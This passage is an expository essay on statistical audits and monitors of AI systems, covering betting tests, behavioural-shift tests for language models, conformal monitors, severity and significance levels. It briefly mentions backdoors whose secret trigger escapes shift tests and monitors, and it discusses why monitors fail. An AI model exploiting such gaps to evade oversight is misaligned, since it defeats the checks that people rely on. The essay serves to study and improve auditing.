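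When the system had no fault, no method reported one, and all of them passed it at high rates. The better methods took longer to pass it because they kept choosing cases from its weakest groups. A quick pass may therefore be a sign that the audit was undemanding.

The other experiment used a real language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The overall rate was above the 83% standard, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

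Each category made up only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum, so none was a failure mode by itself. But the two worst categories, with accuracies of 58% and 68%, together made up 7.1% of the comparisons and had an accuracy of 63%. The adaptive auditor had only a numerical summary of each note and of the instructions for its category, with no information about which categories were weak. It still learned to sample the weak categories more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84). Apart from an auditor that had prior knowledge of the weak categories, the combination of methods that did best in the simulation also did best here. All 40 repetitions drew on the same 81 notes, so they are weak evidence about how the method would do at another hospital.

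A developer who reports a pass should also report how good the auditor was. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring this to future work. The obvious method seems to be to plant faults in copies of the system and audit them. The developer could then publish how many of the faulty copies passed.

### Testing whether a new version behaves differently

An earlier betting test avoids the search for weak groups by comparing a new version of a model with an approved one. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give both versions the same prompts and score each reply between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two score distributions differ by no more than a tolerance.

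A small neural network φ looks for the difference. After each batch of prompts, it trains on all the scores so far to give high values to the old version's scores and low values to the new version's. Each new prompt then multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^tolerance.

In this test, the distance between the versions is the largest average gap, φ(old score) − φ(new score), that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + tolerance, which is never more than e^tolerance, so the bet is fair. If the network achieves an average gap of 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.0038, the stake takes at least about 67 prompts to reach $20. With the same gap and a tolerance of 0.05, the stake would tend to shrink.

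Richter and colleagues deliberately trained the safety behaviour out of three models. With a tolerance of zero, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even in the versions closest to the original, and the false alarm rate stayed below 4%. But a tolerance of zero also counts harmless changes, so they looked for natural reference points for setting the tolerance. For toxicity, they used 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different random sampling settings. The test then flagged all five versions that they had trained on unrelated tasks. One of these, whose training included describing code and detecting stereotypes, had moved further towards toxicity than a version trained to refuse less.

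For translation, the test compared changes in scores with the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. It detected a switch to a different model, Aya-23-8B, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. Aya was the better translator, so a customer who assumed that every alarm meant a worse model would have rejected an improvement. The test can also miss dangerous changes. Richter and colleagues say they did not design it for highly isolated ones, such as a backdoor that changes behaviour only after a secret trigger.

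Later researchers have made different choices about tolerance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) allows none, taking as its null hypothesis that the model behind a web service has exactly the same parameters as before. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) bases its tolerance on the differences produced by rewordings that shouldn't matter, and counts only larger ones. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether the gap between two groups' approval rates exceeds a legal tolerance. Their audits were often inconclusive for systems near the limit, and the three researchers don't claim exact error guarantees for their stopping thresholds.

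*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search for behavioural changes that nobody specified beforehand, followed by a statistical check. The search consistently recovered changes that the researchers had planted. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) extend adaptive bets to monitoring a system in use, where no second version runs alongside it for comparison.

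### What the auditor still has to choose

Betting protects the auditor's freedom to change course during the audit, but several choices come before the first case.

The share ε determines how small a weak spot can be and still count. The model's null covers every possible set of inputs, including sets that nobody could describe. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, one such set consists of every input it gets wrong, plus enough inputs it gets right to reach the share ε. With ε at 5% and q at 83%, the null is then true only if the system fails on at most 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.85% of all inputs. With ε at 20%, the limit is 3.4%. A system with failures scattered over 2% of inputs therefore violates the null at ε = 5%, although perhaps no auditor could predict the failures well enough to show it. Auditors who care only about groups that a customer could recognise should restrict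 the null to those groups in advance. The bets remain valid as long as the auditor bets only on those groups.

The standard q sets how poor a result must be to count as a failure. In the clinical notes, 11 categories fell below a standard of 83%, but none would have fallen below 55%. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking ε and q from regulations or fairness requirements where these exist, and trying a range of values where they don't. An auditor who tries a range should publish every result, since picking the value that gives the desired verdict would bring back the problem the bets were meant to solve.

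A larger budget m gives the auditor more time to find a fault before the system can pass, but it also requires more testing for every pass. One suggestion is to set m to the number of attempts a typical user would make. In the GPQA simulation, budgets of 10, 40 and 70 gave similar results, but the fault affected 42% of questions, so this is less reassuring about rare faults.

The scoring rule determines what counts as a failure. In the clinical notes, an annotator's mistake counted against the pipeline. An automated judge can distort the result more. Suppose a group's true score is 90%, and the judge catches every real failure but also marks 10% of correct answers as failures. The recorded score is then 81%, so an audit that requires 83% will eventually reject the system even though its true score meets the standard.

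Auditors of a new product may have no real inputs to sample and so have to write their own. The results then apply to the mixture of cases they wrote, and a group that makes up 5% of that mixture may be much rarer among customers.

The search strategy and the bet largely determine whether the auditor finds anything. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends checking a bet's power, typically by simulation, when designing a trial. An auditor can do the same by simulating weak groups of several sizes and scores and counting how often the planned audit rejects the model's null and how often it passes the system.

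## Reading a rejection and a failure to reject

Suppose an auditor logs seven failures in 299 runs of the office agent and rejects the claim "at most 1%". In doing so, the auditor assumes that the runs were independent, that the tasks were a random sample of customers' tasks, and that the reviewer judged every run correctly. If the claim and all these assumptions are true, the probability of seven or more failures is only 0.032. The result is therefore evidence that at least one of them is false, but it doesn't show which.

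Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. Someone who tests a theory of light also relies on theories about the lenses and the detector, so a failed prediction could be due to an error in any of these theories.

A false assumption can easily make a safe agent fail the test. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, but the reviewer also marks 2% of sound runs as failures. The reviewer then records about 2.5% of runs as failures, and the probability of seven or more is 0.62. Or suppose the reviewer is perfect, but the tasks come in 23 batches of 13, and the agent fails on every task in 1% of the batches and on none in the rest. The failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit, but the probability of seven or more failures is 0.21.

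Auditors can often test the other parts of the bundle separately. A second reviewer can reread the logs, and the auditor can check whether all seven failures came from one batch. These checks would catch both problems above.

### Betting against exchangeability

Many monitors of deployed systems assume exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the data is equally probable. Independent observations from an unchanging source are exchangeable. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes exchangeability as the formal version of the idea that the future looks like the past.

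A conformal test martingale is a series of bets against exchangeability. The monitor gives each new observation a strangeness score, such as the size of a forecasting error, and ranks that score among the scores so far. If the new score is the third highest of 100, its conformal p-value is a random number between 0.02 and 0.03. If the data are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

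The monitor then bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. One possible bet multiplies the stake by

0.5 / √p.

The average multiplier is 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.5 reduces $1 to about 71 cents, but three p-values of 0.02 in a row turn $1 into about $44. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches $20 has a level of 0.05.

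This is attractive when nobody can list the possible faults, because the guarantee doesn't require a model of either normal or faulty behaviour. The bet still implies an alternative in which new scores tend to be higher than old ones. A system that is getting worse would produce such scores, but so could errors that rise and fall slowly.

### A monitor that fired in every run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a monitor of this kind to three forecasting models. Each model predicted the next 96 values of a data stream. The models stayed fixed, but a small filter corrected their forecasts and kept learning as the true values arrived. The monitor tracked the filter's errors, and an alarm made the filter adapt faster for a while.

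Han and Qu ran this system and two variants on five uncorrupted public datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic data. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about 7 of the 135 runs would have had an alarm at level 0.05. The monitor fired at least once in all 135, and in half of them it first fired within about 460 steps. The runs replayed the same five streams, so they aren't 135 independent cases, but this is still far more alarms than the guarantee would suggest.

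A programming error could have caused this, so Han and Qu also ran the monitor on synthetic data.

| What the monitor read | Runs in which it fired |
|---|---|
| Independent random scores | At most 1 of 60 in each condition |
| The full system's errors on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 |
| Errors on the five real streams | 135 of 135 |

The top row makes a simple programming error unlikely. The monitor's alarms correctly rejected exchangeability, because the scores weren't exchangeable. The mistake was to treat an alarm as a sign of drift that called for faster adaptation. The real streams may have contained some drift, since Han and Qu checked only that nobody had tampered with them, but the synthetic data in the middle row contained none.

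Acting on the alarms increased the errors in the weather data, because repeated alarms during a short burst of large errors kept the filter adapting too fast. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was about 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the errors grew so large that a safeguard ended the runs. Han and Qu traced this mainly to a response that reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty.

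### What the follow-up found

In October 2026, a follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, identified several reasons why the scores weren't exchangeable. One is overlap. Each forecast covers 96 steps and the system makes a new one at every step, so two consecutive scores depend on 95 of the same values. A single strange value can therefore raise 96 scores in a row. In the idealised case that Han and colleagues analyse, the correlation between scores k steps apart is

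(96 − k) / 96

for k up to 96, which is about 0.99 for neighbours.

To isolate this effect, they simulated a scorer that was given the truth and so had nothing to learn. They used the textbook version of the monitor, which does have a proven guarantee for exchangeable scores. The monitor's stake reached $20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared their values. Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in this case.

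The alarms in the original drift-free simulation had another cause. The filter was still estimating how noisy the data were, and its scores rose slowly as the estimate settled. Variants that kept updating this estimate set off alarms in all 60 runs, while variants that held it fixed did so in only 1 to 3. But holding it fixed made no difference on the real streams, where the monitor still fired in 45 of 45 runs. The forecasting models' own errors, with no filter involved, also set off alarms in 45 of 45. So the alarms on the real streams had a different main cause from those in the simulation.

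Han and colleagues also found that the filter could hide a real change. When they introduced a sustained shift, a related detector that monitored the fixed models' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the shift. When the same detector monitored the filter's errors, it raised no alarm in any of the 45 runs, because the filter had already adapted. An auditor who monitors a system that keeps learning should therefore keep a fixed copy for comparison.

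### Running the test where no fault is present

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who deploys such a monitor report how often it fires on clean data, and test the deployed version over its full running time on data that satisfy the null. This addresses part of Duhem's problem. If a monitor fires in every run, whether or not there is a harmful change, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so provides no evidence of harm.

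The control has to include whatever produces the scores. Han and Qu's monitor passed when they gave it independent random scores, and the problem appeared only when they also ran the filter, so a developer who stopped after the first test would have been wrongly reassured. Sixty runs are also a small sample, since one alarm in 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate of up to about 7.7%.

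For the office agent, the company could replay through the monitor several months of logs that reviewers had checked thoroughly and found sound. If the monitor fires on most of those months, the company should fix it before investigating the agent. Reviewers may still have missed faults in those logs, so synthetic controls are worth running too.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Even a monitor that works as intended may fire because of a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the data are no longer exchangeable, but the predictions may be just as good, because the system was trained on plenty of data from young adults and their risk is easier to predict.

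WATCH runs two monitors side by side. One looks only at the inputs, such as patients' ages. The other looks at prediction errors, and adapts when the input monitor detects a shift. It does this by giving each earlier case a weight proportional to

g(x) / f(x),

where f(x) is the density of inputs like x before the shift and g(x) is their density afterwards. The monitor therefore compares a new young patient mainly with earlier young patients.

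| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Stays quiet | The inputs have shifted, but the system can adapt |
| Fires | Fires | The inputs have shifted too far for the system to adapt |
| Stays quiet | Fires | The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed |

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on medical spending data. When they created a shift that didn't reduce the reliability of the system's predictions, an ordinary conformal monitor raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When they made a harmful change to the relationship between inputs and outcomes, WATCH detected it after about 116 cases on average, compared with about 537 for a method that tracked the system's failures directly and had a comparable guarantee.

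WATCH's null hypothesis still combines two claims, that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed and that the estimated weights are correct, so poor weights alone can set off the error monitor. The diagnosis can also be wrong. If the patients get older and a new microbe appears at the same time, both monitors may fire, and someone following the table would attribute the alarm to the patients' ages. "Harmful" here means roughly that the system can't adapt, which isn't the same as harm to patients.

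The paper's main theorem also needed a correction. The first four versions omitted a condition, and the fifth gives a counterexample to the original statement. The missing condition is that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say their experiments are unaffected because the null they tested implies the condition. Overlapping forecasts violate it, because the latest score predicts the next one much better than an old score does. WATCH alone therefore wouldn't solve the problem Han and colleagues found.

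### Rejections that name the fault

A narrower null can make a rejection much more informative. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real-world process, such as a patient's response to treatment. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) develops a way to test such models with records of past decisions. It includes a case study of the Pulse Physiology Engine, which simulates human physiology.

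Doctors don't choose treatments at random. If they gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the recovery rate among those patients would underestimate how well the drug would work for everyone. The records may not contain the doctors' reasons, so even unlimited data may not reveal the drug's true effect. Taufiq instead derives bounds on the effect that hold whatever the doctors' reasons were.

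The simplest case has one treatment decision. Suppose a twin predicts that 90% of patients would recover if all of them received a certain drug. In the records of 1,000 patients, 600 received it and 420 of those recovered. We don't know how the other 400 would have done with the drug. The recovery rate if everyone had received it could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 400 would have recovered, to 82%, if all of them would have. The twin's prediction is above this range.

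To allow for sampling error, the tester can test the null hypothesis that the prediction is no higher than the true upper bound. If that were true, at most 10% of patients would receive the drug and fail to recover. The records contain 180 such patients out of 1,000, which would have a probability below 10⁻¹² under the null. To detect a twin whose prediction is too low, the tester tests a second null, that the prediction is no lower than the true lower bound. Checking 50 predictions in both directions involves 100 nulls, so Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value of at most 0.0005 to reject each one, and the first null here would still easily be rejected.

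The developer can conclude from the rejection that the twin is too optimistic about this drug for these patients. This conclusion depends on the records being accurate and the patients being representative, but not on any assumption about the doctors' reasons. Avoiding that assumption makes the test less powerful. It would not reject a prediction of 75% even if the true rate were 50%, because both are within the bounds. If only 5% of patients had received the drug, the bounds would be 95 percentage points apart and would rule out very little.

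The same approach could work for the office agent. Its developer can do little with the finding that "something about the scores has changed", but would know where to look after learning that "the agent leaks records more often than claimed when the request comes from a manager". An auditor can get a rejection that specific only by testing an equally specific claim.

### What a failure to reject supports

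If a test doesn't reject a safety claim, the claim may be true, or the test may have been too weak to show that it is false. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) proposes a way to judge how much the result supports. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false.

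In their example, a tester takes 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2 and tests the null that the true average μ is at most 12. The test rejects the null if the sample average is above about 12.4. It comes out at 12.3, so the test doesn't reject. The severity with which a claim of the form "μ is at most μ₁" passes is then

SEV(μ ≤ μ₁) = P(sample average > 12.3, if μ = μ₁).

For "μ is at most 12.1", the severity is only 0.16. If the true average were just above 12.1, the sample average would still be 12.3 or less about 84% of the time, so this result is poor evidence that the true average is 12.1 or lower. The severity is 0.31 for "at most 12.2", 0.95 for "at most 12.63", and more than 0.999 for "at most 13".

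The same calculation works for the office agent. None of the results in this table rejects "at most 1%" at level 0.05, but they support very different conclusions.

| Failures in 299 runs | Severity of "at most 1%" | Severity of "at most 2%" | Severity of "at most 3%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.998 | Above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

After three failures, the developer may not say that the test supports "at most 1%", even though it didn't reject that claim. The lowest limit that passes with severity 0.95 is about 2.6%. The test's power against a rate of 2% is 0.39, which equals the severity for "at most 2%" after six failures, the worst result that doesn't lead to rejection. Severity improves on power here because it is higher when the test records fewer failures.

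Severity also limits what an auditor can infer from a rejection. After seven failures, the claim that the rate is above 1% passes with severity 0.97, but the claim that it is above 2% passes with only 0.61. Neither number is the probability that the claim is true. Mayo and Spanos say that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and that it is a property of the whole test procedure, including the inference, rather than of the claim itself.

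### Severity needs departures too

The phrase "had the claim been false" reintroduces the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the developer claims that no hidden trigger makes the agent misbehave, and 299 random tasks produce no failures. If one task in 100 would set off the trigger, the test had a 0.95 probability of exposing it. If one in 10,000 would, the probability was only 0.03. If the trigger is a phrase that never appears in the test tasks, the probability was zero. The test of this claim therefore has no single severity until someone specifies what kind of trigger to consider.

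Mayo and Spanos have a good answer when departures from the claim can be ordered by size. They evaluate the severity of "at most 2%" at a rate of exactly 2%, because any higher rate would have been even more likely to produce a worse log than the one observed. The tester doesn't need to know the true rate, or to weight each possible rate as a Bayesian would.

For pure significance tests, they quote David Cox and David Hinkley's remark that the tester needs "some idea of the type of departure" to look for. They think such an idea is enough to assess how well the test probes those departures, and the assessment can sometimes be qualitative. A tester can even leave the alternative implicit if the conclusion is modest. Rejecting independence, for example, doesn't show which kind of dependence is present. On this view, Han and Qu's monitor gave good grounds for rejecting exchangeability but not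 for inferring drift.

This reply seems convincing for rejections but weaker for failures to reject, which matter more to a developer who wants to claim that a system is safe. Mayo and Spanos allow a tester to accept a model's assumptions as adequate if they survive stringent probing for violations. But Freedman showed that no test has much power against dependence in general, so the probing can be stringent only against particular kinds of dependence. Severity does not require a fully specified alternative, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma does, but it still requires a list of departures to test for, such as a set of planted faults.

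### Restricting, repairing or narrowing

After a rejection, a company can restrict the system's use, repair the system or narrow the claim. Suppose five of the seven failures involved contracts in Portuguese. The company could send those contracts to staff, retrain the agent on them, or claim only that the agent fails on at most 1% of other tasks. Narrowing the claim without restricting use would not help customers with Portuguese contracts.

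The developer could also blame another part of the bundle, such as the reviewer. Duhem's problem means this is always possible, and sometimes it is right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its predicted position. Astronomers later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and the fault turned out to be in Newton's theory. Both proposals were reasonable because observers could check them.

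An auditor can also ask a developer who blames the reviewer to test that excuse. A second reviewer could judge a mix of flagged and unflagged logs without knowing which were which. If the second reviewer finds the same seven failures, the excuse has failed a fair test.

Narrowing a claim makes it untestable if the exclusions depend on the failures themselves. The claim "the system fails on at most 1% of tasks under normal conditions" can never be rejected if the developer decides afterwards that every failure happened under abnormal conditions. A useful exclusion lets someone decide before a run whether the claim covers it. Excluding "contracts in Portuguese" allows this, but excluding "confusing requests" probably doesn't. The narrowed claim must also still cover most of what customers do, because many precise exclusions can leave it true and testable but useless.

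Even a sensible revision of the claim needs fresh data. Suppose the agent fails on 3% of every kind of task, and the auditor tries 15 tasks of each of 20 kinds. About 13 kinds will have no failures by luck. If the developer now claims a failure rate of at most 1% on just those kinds, the old log contains about 190 relevant runs and no failures. An auditor who forgot how the developer had chosen the kinds would calculate that "at most 1.6%" passes with severity 0.95, although the true rate is 3%. The actual severity is zero, because selecting only the kinds without failures guarantees that the relevant runs contain none, whatever the true rate. In 299 fresh runs on the same 13 kinds, the agent would fail seven or more times with probability 0.79, and that many failures would reject the revised claim.

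A repair also needs to be tested on fresh cases, because an agent that has trained on the seven failed tasks may have learned only those seven. The new test should cover the other tasks too, in case the repair broke something that used to work.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of wrongly certifying an agent. Suppose the developer must reject the null "1% or more" by completing 299 runs without a failure. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass in about 5% of attempts, but if the developer tried ten times, making trivial changes between attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. The auditor can prevent this by dividing the 5% significance level among the attempts in advance, with 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second, and so on. The developer would then need 368 clean runs on the first attempt and 437 on the second, and the total chance of wrongly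 certifying the agent would stay below 5% however many times the developer tried.

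## Whether the choices are arbitrary

Whoever divides a 5% significance level among several attempts has first chosen the 5%. Someone has also chosen to count failures, to reject the claim after seven of them and to stop after 299 runs. A developer whose agent fails the test may call these choices arbitrary, and a customer may say the same if it passes. They could mean any of four things:

- The evidence doesn't settle the choice.
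- Nothing constrains the choice, so any other would have been just as good.
- The auditor gave no reason for the choice.
- The auditor made the choice after seeing the data.

Evidence rarely settles any of these choices, which is usually harmless. No study can show whether the speed limit outside a school should be 20 or 25 miles an hour, but 90 would clearly be wrong. The table applies the same distinction to an audit.

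| Choice | What the evidence leaves open | What still constrains the auditor | Risk of choosing after seeing the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic: number of failures | Which feature of the log matters | Unsafe agents should tend to score higher than safe ones | Almost every log has some odd feature |
| Region: seven or more | Which of many regions of the same level to use | It should be a good region against a fault worth catching | The auditor can draw the region around the result |
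| Level: 0.05 | How improbable is too improbable | The costs of the two kinds of error | The stated level is no longer the error rate |
| Stopping point: 299 runs | How much data is enough | The budget, and the smallest fault the test should catch | Stopping at a low p-value rejects true claims too often |

Something always constrains the choice. An auditor who gave no reason for it can often still supply one. Choosing after seeing the data is the most serious fault, because it can invalidate the test's error rate even if the auditor would have made the same choice beforehand.

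### Conventions and costs

Popper treated the threshold for ruling out improbable events as a methodological decision, and Gillies tried to write such decisions down as a rule. Neither thought the evidence determined them. A convention can be useful even if another would have worked equally well, as with driving on the left. But a convention about levels and low probabilities only gets auditors to agree with each other. If they all followed the low-probability rule, they would all reach the same odd verdicts about the office agent.

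The usual significance levels have little theory behind them. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) quotes a textbook of the time that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as common levels and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

Neyman's answer was to consider the consequences of error. Mayo (1983) recounts in *An Objective Theory of Statistical Testing* that Neyman and Pearson thought mathematics could show how to control the risks of error, but left the balance between them to the investigator. In a 1950 textbook, Neyman called it "a subjective matter" which of the two errors is more important to avoid. The consequences give the auditor a reason to choose one level over another, though someone with different interests may not accept it.

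### Working out the level

Suppose a company can choose between two tests of its agent. One has a level of 0.01 and detects 40% of faulty agents. The other has a level of 0.10 and detects 70%. A false alarm, which withholds a sound agent, costs 1 unit, and a miss, which releases a faulty one, costs 50. If f is the probability that the agent is faulty, the expected cost is

(1 − f) × level × 1 + f × (1 − detection rate) × 50.

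The table also includes two policies that involve no testing.

| Policy | Expected cost if f = 0.05 | Expected cost if f = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Release every agent untested | 2.50 | 0.025 |
| Test at level 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.025 |
| Test at level 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.107 |
| Withhold every agent untested | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If one agent in 20 is faulty, using the looser test costs the company less. The stricter test misses so many faults that the company would do better to withhold every agent. If only one in 2,000 is faulty, using the stricter test costs less, but it is hardly better than not testing, even ignoring the cost of running the test.

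The two tests have the same expected loss when f is about 0.6%. Someone who puts f at 2% and someone who puts it at 10% can therefore agree on the looser test, because it is the better choice whenever f is above 0.6%.

The auditor still has to choose alternatives to use the calculation, because the detection rates depend on them. The rates of 40% for the stricter test and 70% for the looser one might come from planted faults. For a fault that appears only on contracts in Portuguese, they might be 2% and 13%. If f is 1%, the looser test has the lower expected loss for the planted faults (0.25 compared with 0.31), but the stricter test has a slightly lower expected loss for the Portuguese fault (0.50 compared with 0.53). An auditor who can't say which faults to expect has no detection rates to put into the formula.

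There is a way to choose a level without f or a detection rate, which is to make the worst expected cost as small as possible. This is the minimax rule. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gives the textbook result for a one-sided test. If wrongly rejecting the null is K times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the minimax level is 5% when K is 19 and 1% when K is 99. In the worst case, a false null is so nearly true that the test rejects it hardly more often than it would reject a true one. The worst expected costs of the two errors are then K × level and 1 − level, which are equal when

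level = 1 / (K + 1).

By this reasoning, testing a safety claim at 5% suits a company that thinks withholding a safe agent is 19 times as bad as releasing an unsafe one, and few customers would agree. If releasing an unsafe agent is instead 50 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the formula gives a level of 98%, so the auditor would reject nearly every safety claim. But if the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 1% or more, wrongly rejecting it means releasing an unsafe agent, and the level is 1/51, or about 2%. The developer would then need 392 runs without a failure, instead of the 299 needed at 5%.

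Tetenov doesn't think this explains conventional significance levels. The calculation treats an enormous mistake and a tiny one as equally bad, and he doubts that people use 5% because one error is always 19 times worse than the other. The minimax rule also isn't entirely free of prior beliefs, since the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under weak conditions, it is what a Bayesian with the least favourable prior would choose.

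### Whether rejecting a claim takes a value judgment

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid considering the consequences of mistakes. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

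Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Other people can then combine those probabilities with their own judgments of how bad each error would be. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" might be probable enough for someone to inoculate monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. Similarly, one company may use the office agent to draft internal memos while a hospital uses it to send patients' records.

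Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has probability p has accepted the hypothesis that its probability is p, which also takes a value judgment. This seems partly right for an audit. An auditor who reports three failures in 299 runs, with a severity of 0.85 for the claim that the failure rate is at most 2%, hasn't decided whether anyone should use the agent. But the auditor has treated the runs as independent and the reviewer as accurate, and how carefully to check those assumptions depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

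Philosophers still dispute the argument from inductive risk. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* contends that Rudner's later defenders haven't refuted Jeffrey's objection or Isaac Levi's, which is that deciding how to act requires value judgments but deciding what to believe doesn't. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about the original argument but concludes that scientists who advise policy makers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Auditors are usually in that position, since a company or a regulator is waiting for their verdict.

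*The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) distinguishes two uses of the word "reject". A lamp manufacturer who rejects a batch is deciding to keep it off the market, while a geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked is reporting evidence. Birnbaum thought that such a report of evidence should include the probabilities of both types of error.

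A faulty agent is 40 times as likely as a sound one to fail the company's stricter test (0.40/0.01), but only 7 times as likely to fail the looser one (0.70/0.10). A failure on the stricter test is therefore much better evidence of a fault, although relying on the looser test costs less when f is 0.05. An agent that fails the looser test still has only a 27% probability of being faulty. The company should withhold it anyway, because a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, but the audit has not shown that the agent is faulty.

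### Hidden priors

Some Bayesians think choices of this kind are hidden prior probabilities. Mayo quotes two such critics. I. J. Good complained that statisticians who think of themselves as objective don't volunteer that they use judgment. Roger Rosenkrantz objected that Neyman and Pearson's theory has no guidelines for choosing the two error rates and the sample size, whereas a Bayesian can calculate the best experiment from stated beliefs and costs.

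This is partly true. Every rejection region is best against some alternative, so choosing one favours detecting some faults over others. With costs of 1 and 50, a company that picks the looser test is acting as if f were above 0.6%.

But the choice doesn't reveal what the company believes, because it is consistent with any beliefs and costs for which the odds of a fault, multiplied by the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, exceed 0.3. A company that put f at 6% and the cost of a miss at only 5 times that of a false alarm would choose the same test. A company that has always used 0.10 may have no view about f. The Bayesians have a stronger case when they ask auditors to write down their judgments. That would answer the complaint that the auditor gave no reason, and auditors can do it without turning every judgment into a prior.

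### Subtracting out the auditor's choices

Mayo accepts that testers need judgment, but denies that this makes what we learn from a test subjective. Her example is a test of whether DDT gives houseflies longer wings. Untreated flies have wings averaging 45.5 mm, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and a sample of 100 treated flies averages 46.5 mm. At a significance level of 0.02, the threshold for rejecting "no increase" is a sample average of about 46.3 mm, so the test rejects it. A DDT manufacturer who feared a ban could set the level at 0.001, which would raise the threshold to about 46.7 mm. The test would then not reject "no increase" on the same data.

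Mayo answers that a reader can remove the influence of the manufacturer's chosen level by calculating how often 100 flies would average 46.5 mm or more under different true averages. This would happen about 0.6% of the time if the true average were 45.5 mm, 2% if it were 45.7 mm and 84% if it were 46.9 mm. The sample is therefore good evidence that the true average is above 45.7 mm and poor evidence that it is above 46.9 mm, whatever level the manufacturer chose. Mayo and Spanos later used the same calculation for severity.

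A developer also gains very little by choosing a small number of runs, provided that the developer publishes that number and readers calculate the severity. Suppose a developer tests the claim that the failure rate is "at most 1%" at level 0.05 with only 20 runs. The test rejects the claim after two or more failures, so an agent that fails 5% of the time passes with probability 0.74. But if there are no failures in the 20 runs, a reader can calculate that the lowest limit on the failure rate supported with severity 0.95 is about 14%.

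A bad choice of statistic is harder to correct for afterwards. If the developer recorded only whether the agent finished its tasks, nobody can calculate from that record how often it broke rules. Mayo worked out her defence for a common type of test about a single average, where everyone already knows what to measure. People often disagree about what to measure in a learned system.

### Choosing the level after seeing the p-value

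The DDT manufacturer at least chose the significance level before measuring any flies. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (Hemerik and Koning, 2025) examines what happens when a researcher chooses it after calculating the p-value. Hemerik and Koning worried about proposals to lower the standard level from 0.05 to 0.005. If only some journals adopt the new standard, a researcher may be tempted to claim a level of 0.005 when the p-value is that low, and 0.05 when it isn't.

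If the null is true, this researcher still rejects it only 5% of the time overall, but the levels she claims are inaccurate. She claims 0.005 only when she has already rejected the null, so the false rejection rate among those claims is 100%, or 200 times the stated rate. When she claims 0.05, the rate is about 4.5%. Across all her results, the ratio of the actual rate to the stated one averages 1.9. If she can claim any level up to some limit, and always claims the p-value when it is below that limit, the average ratio is infinite.

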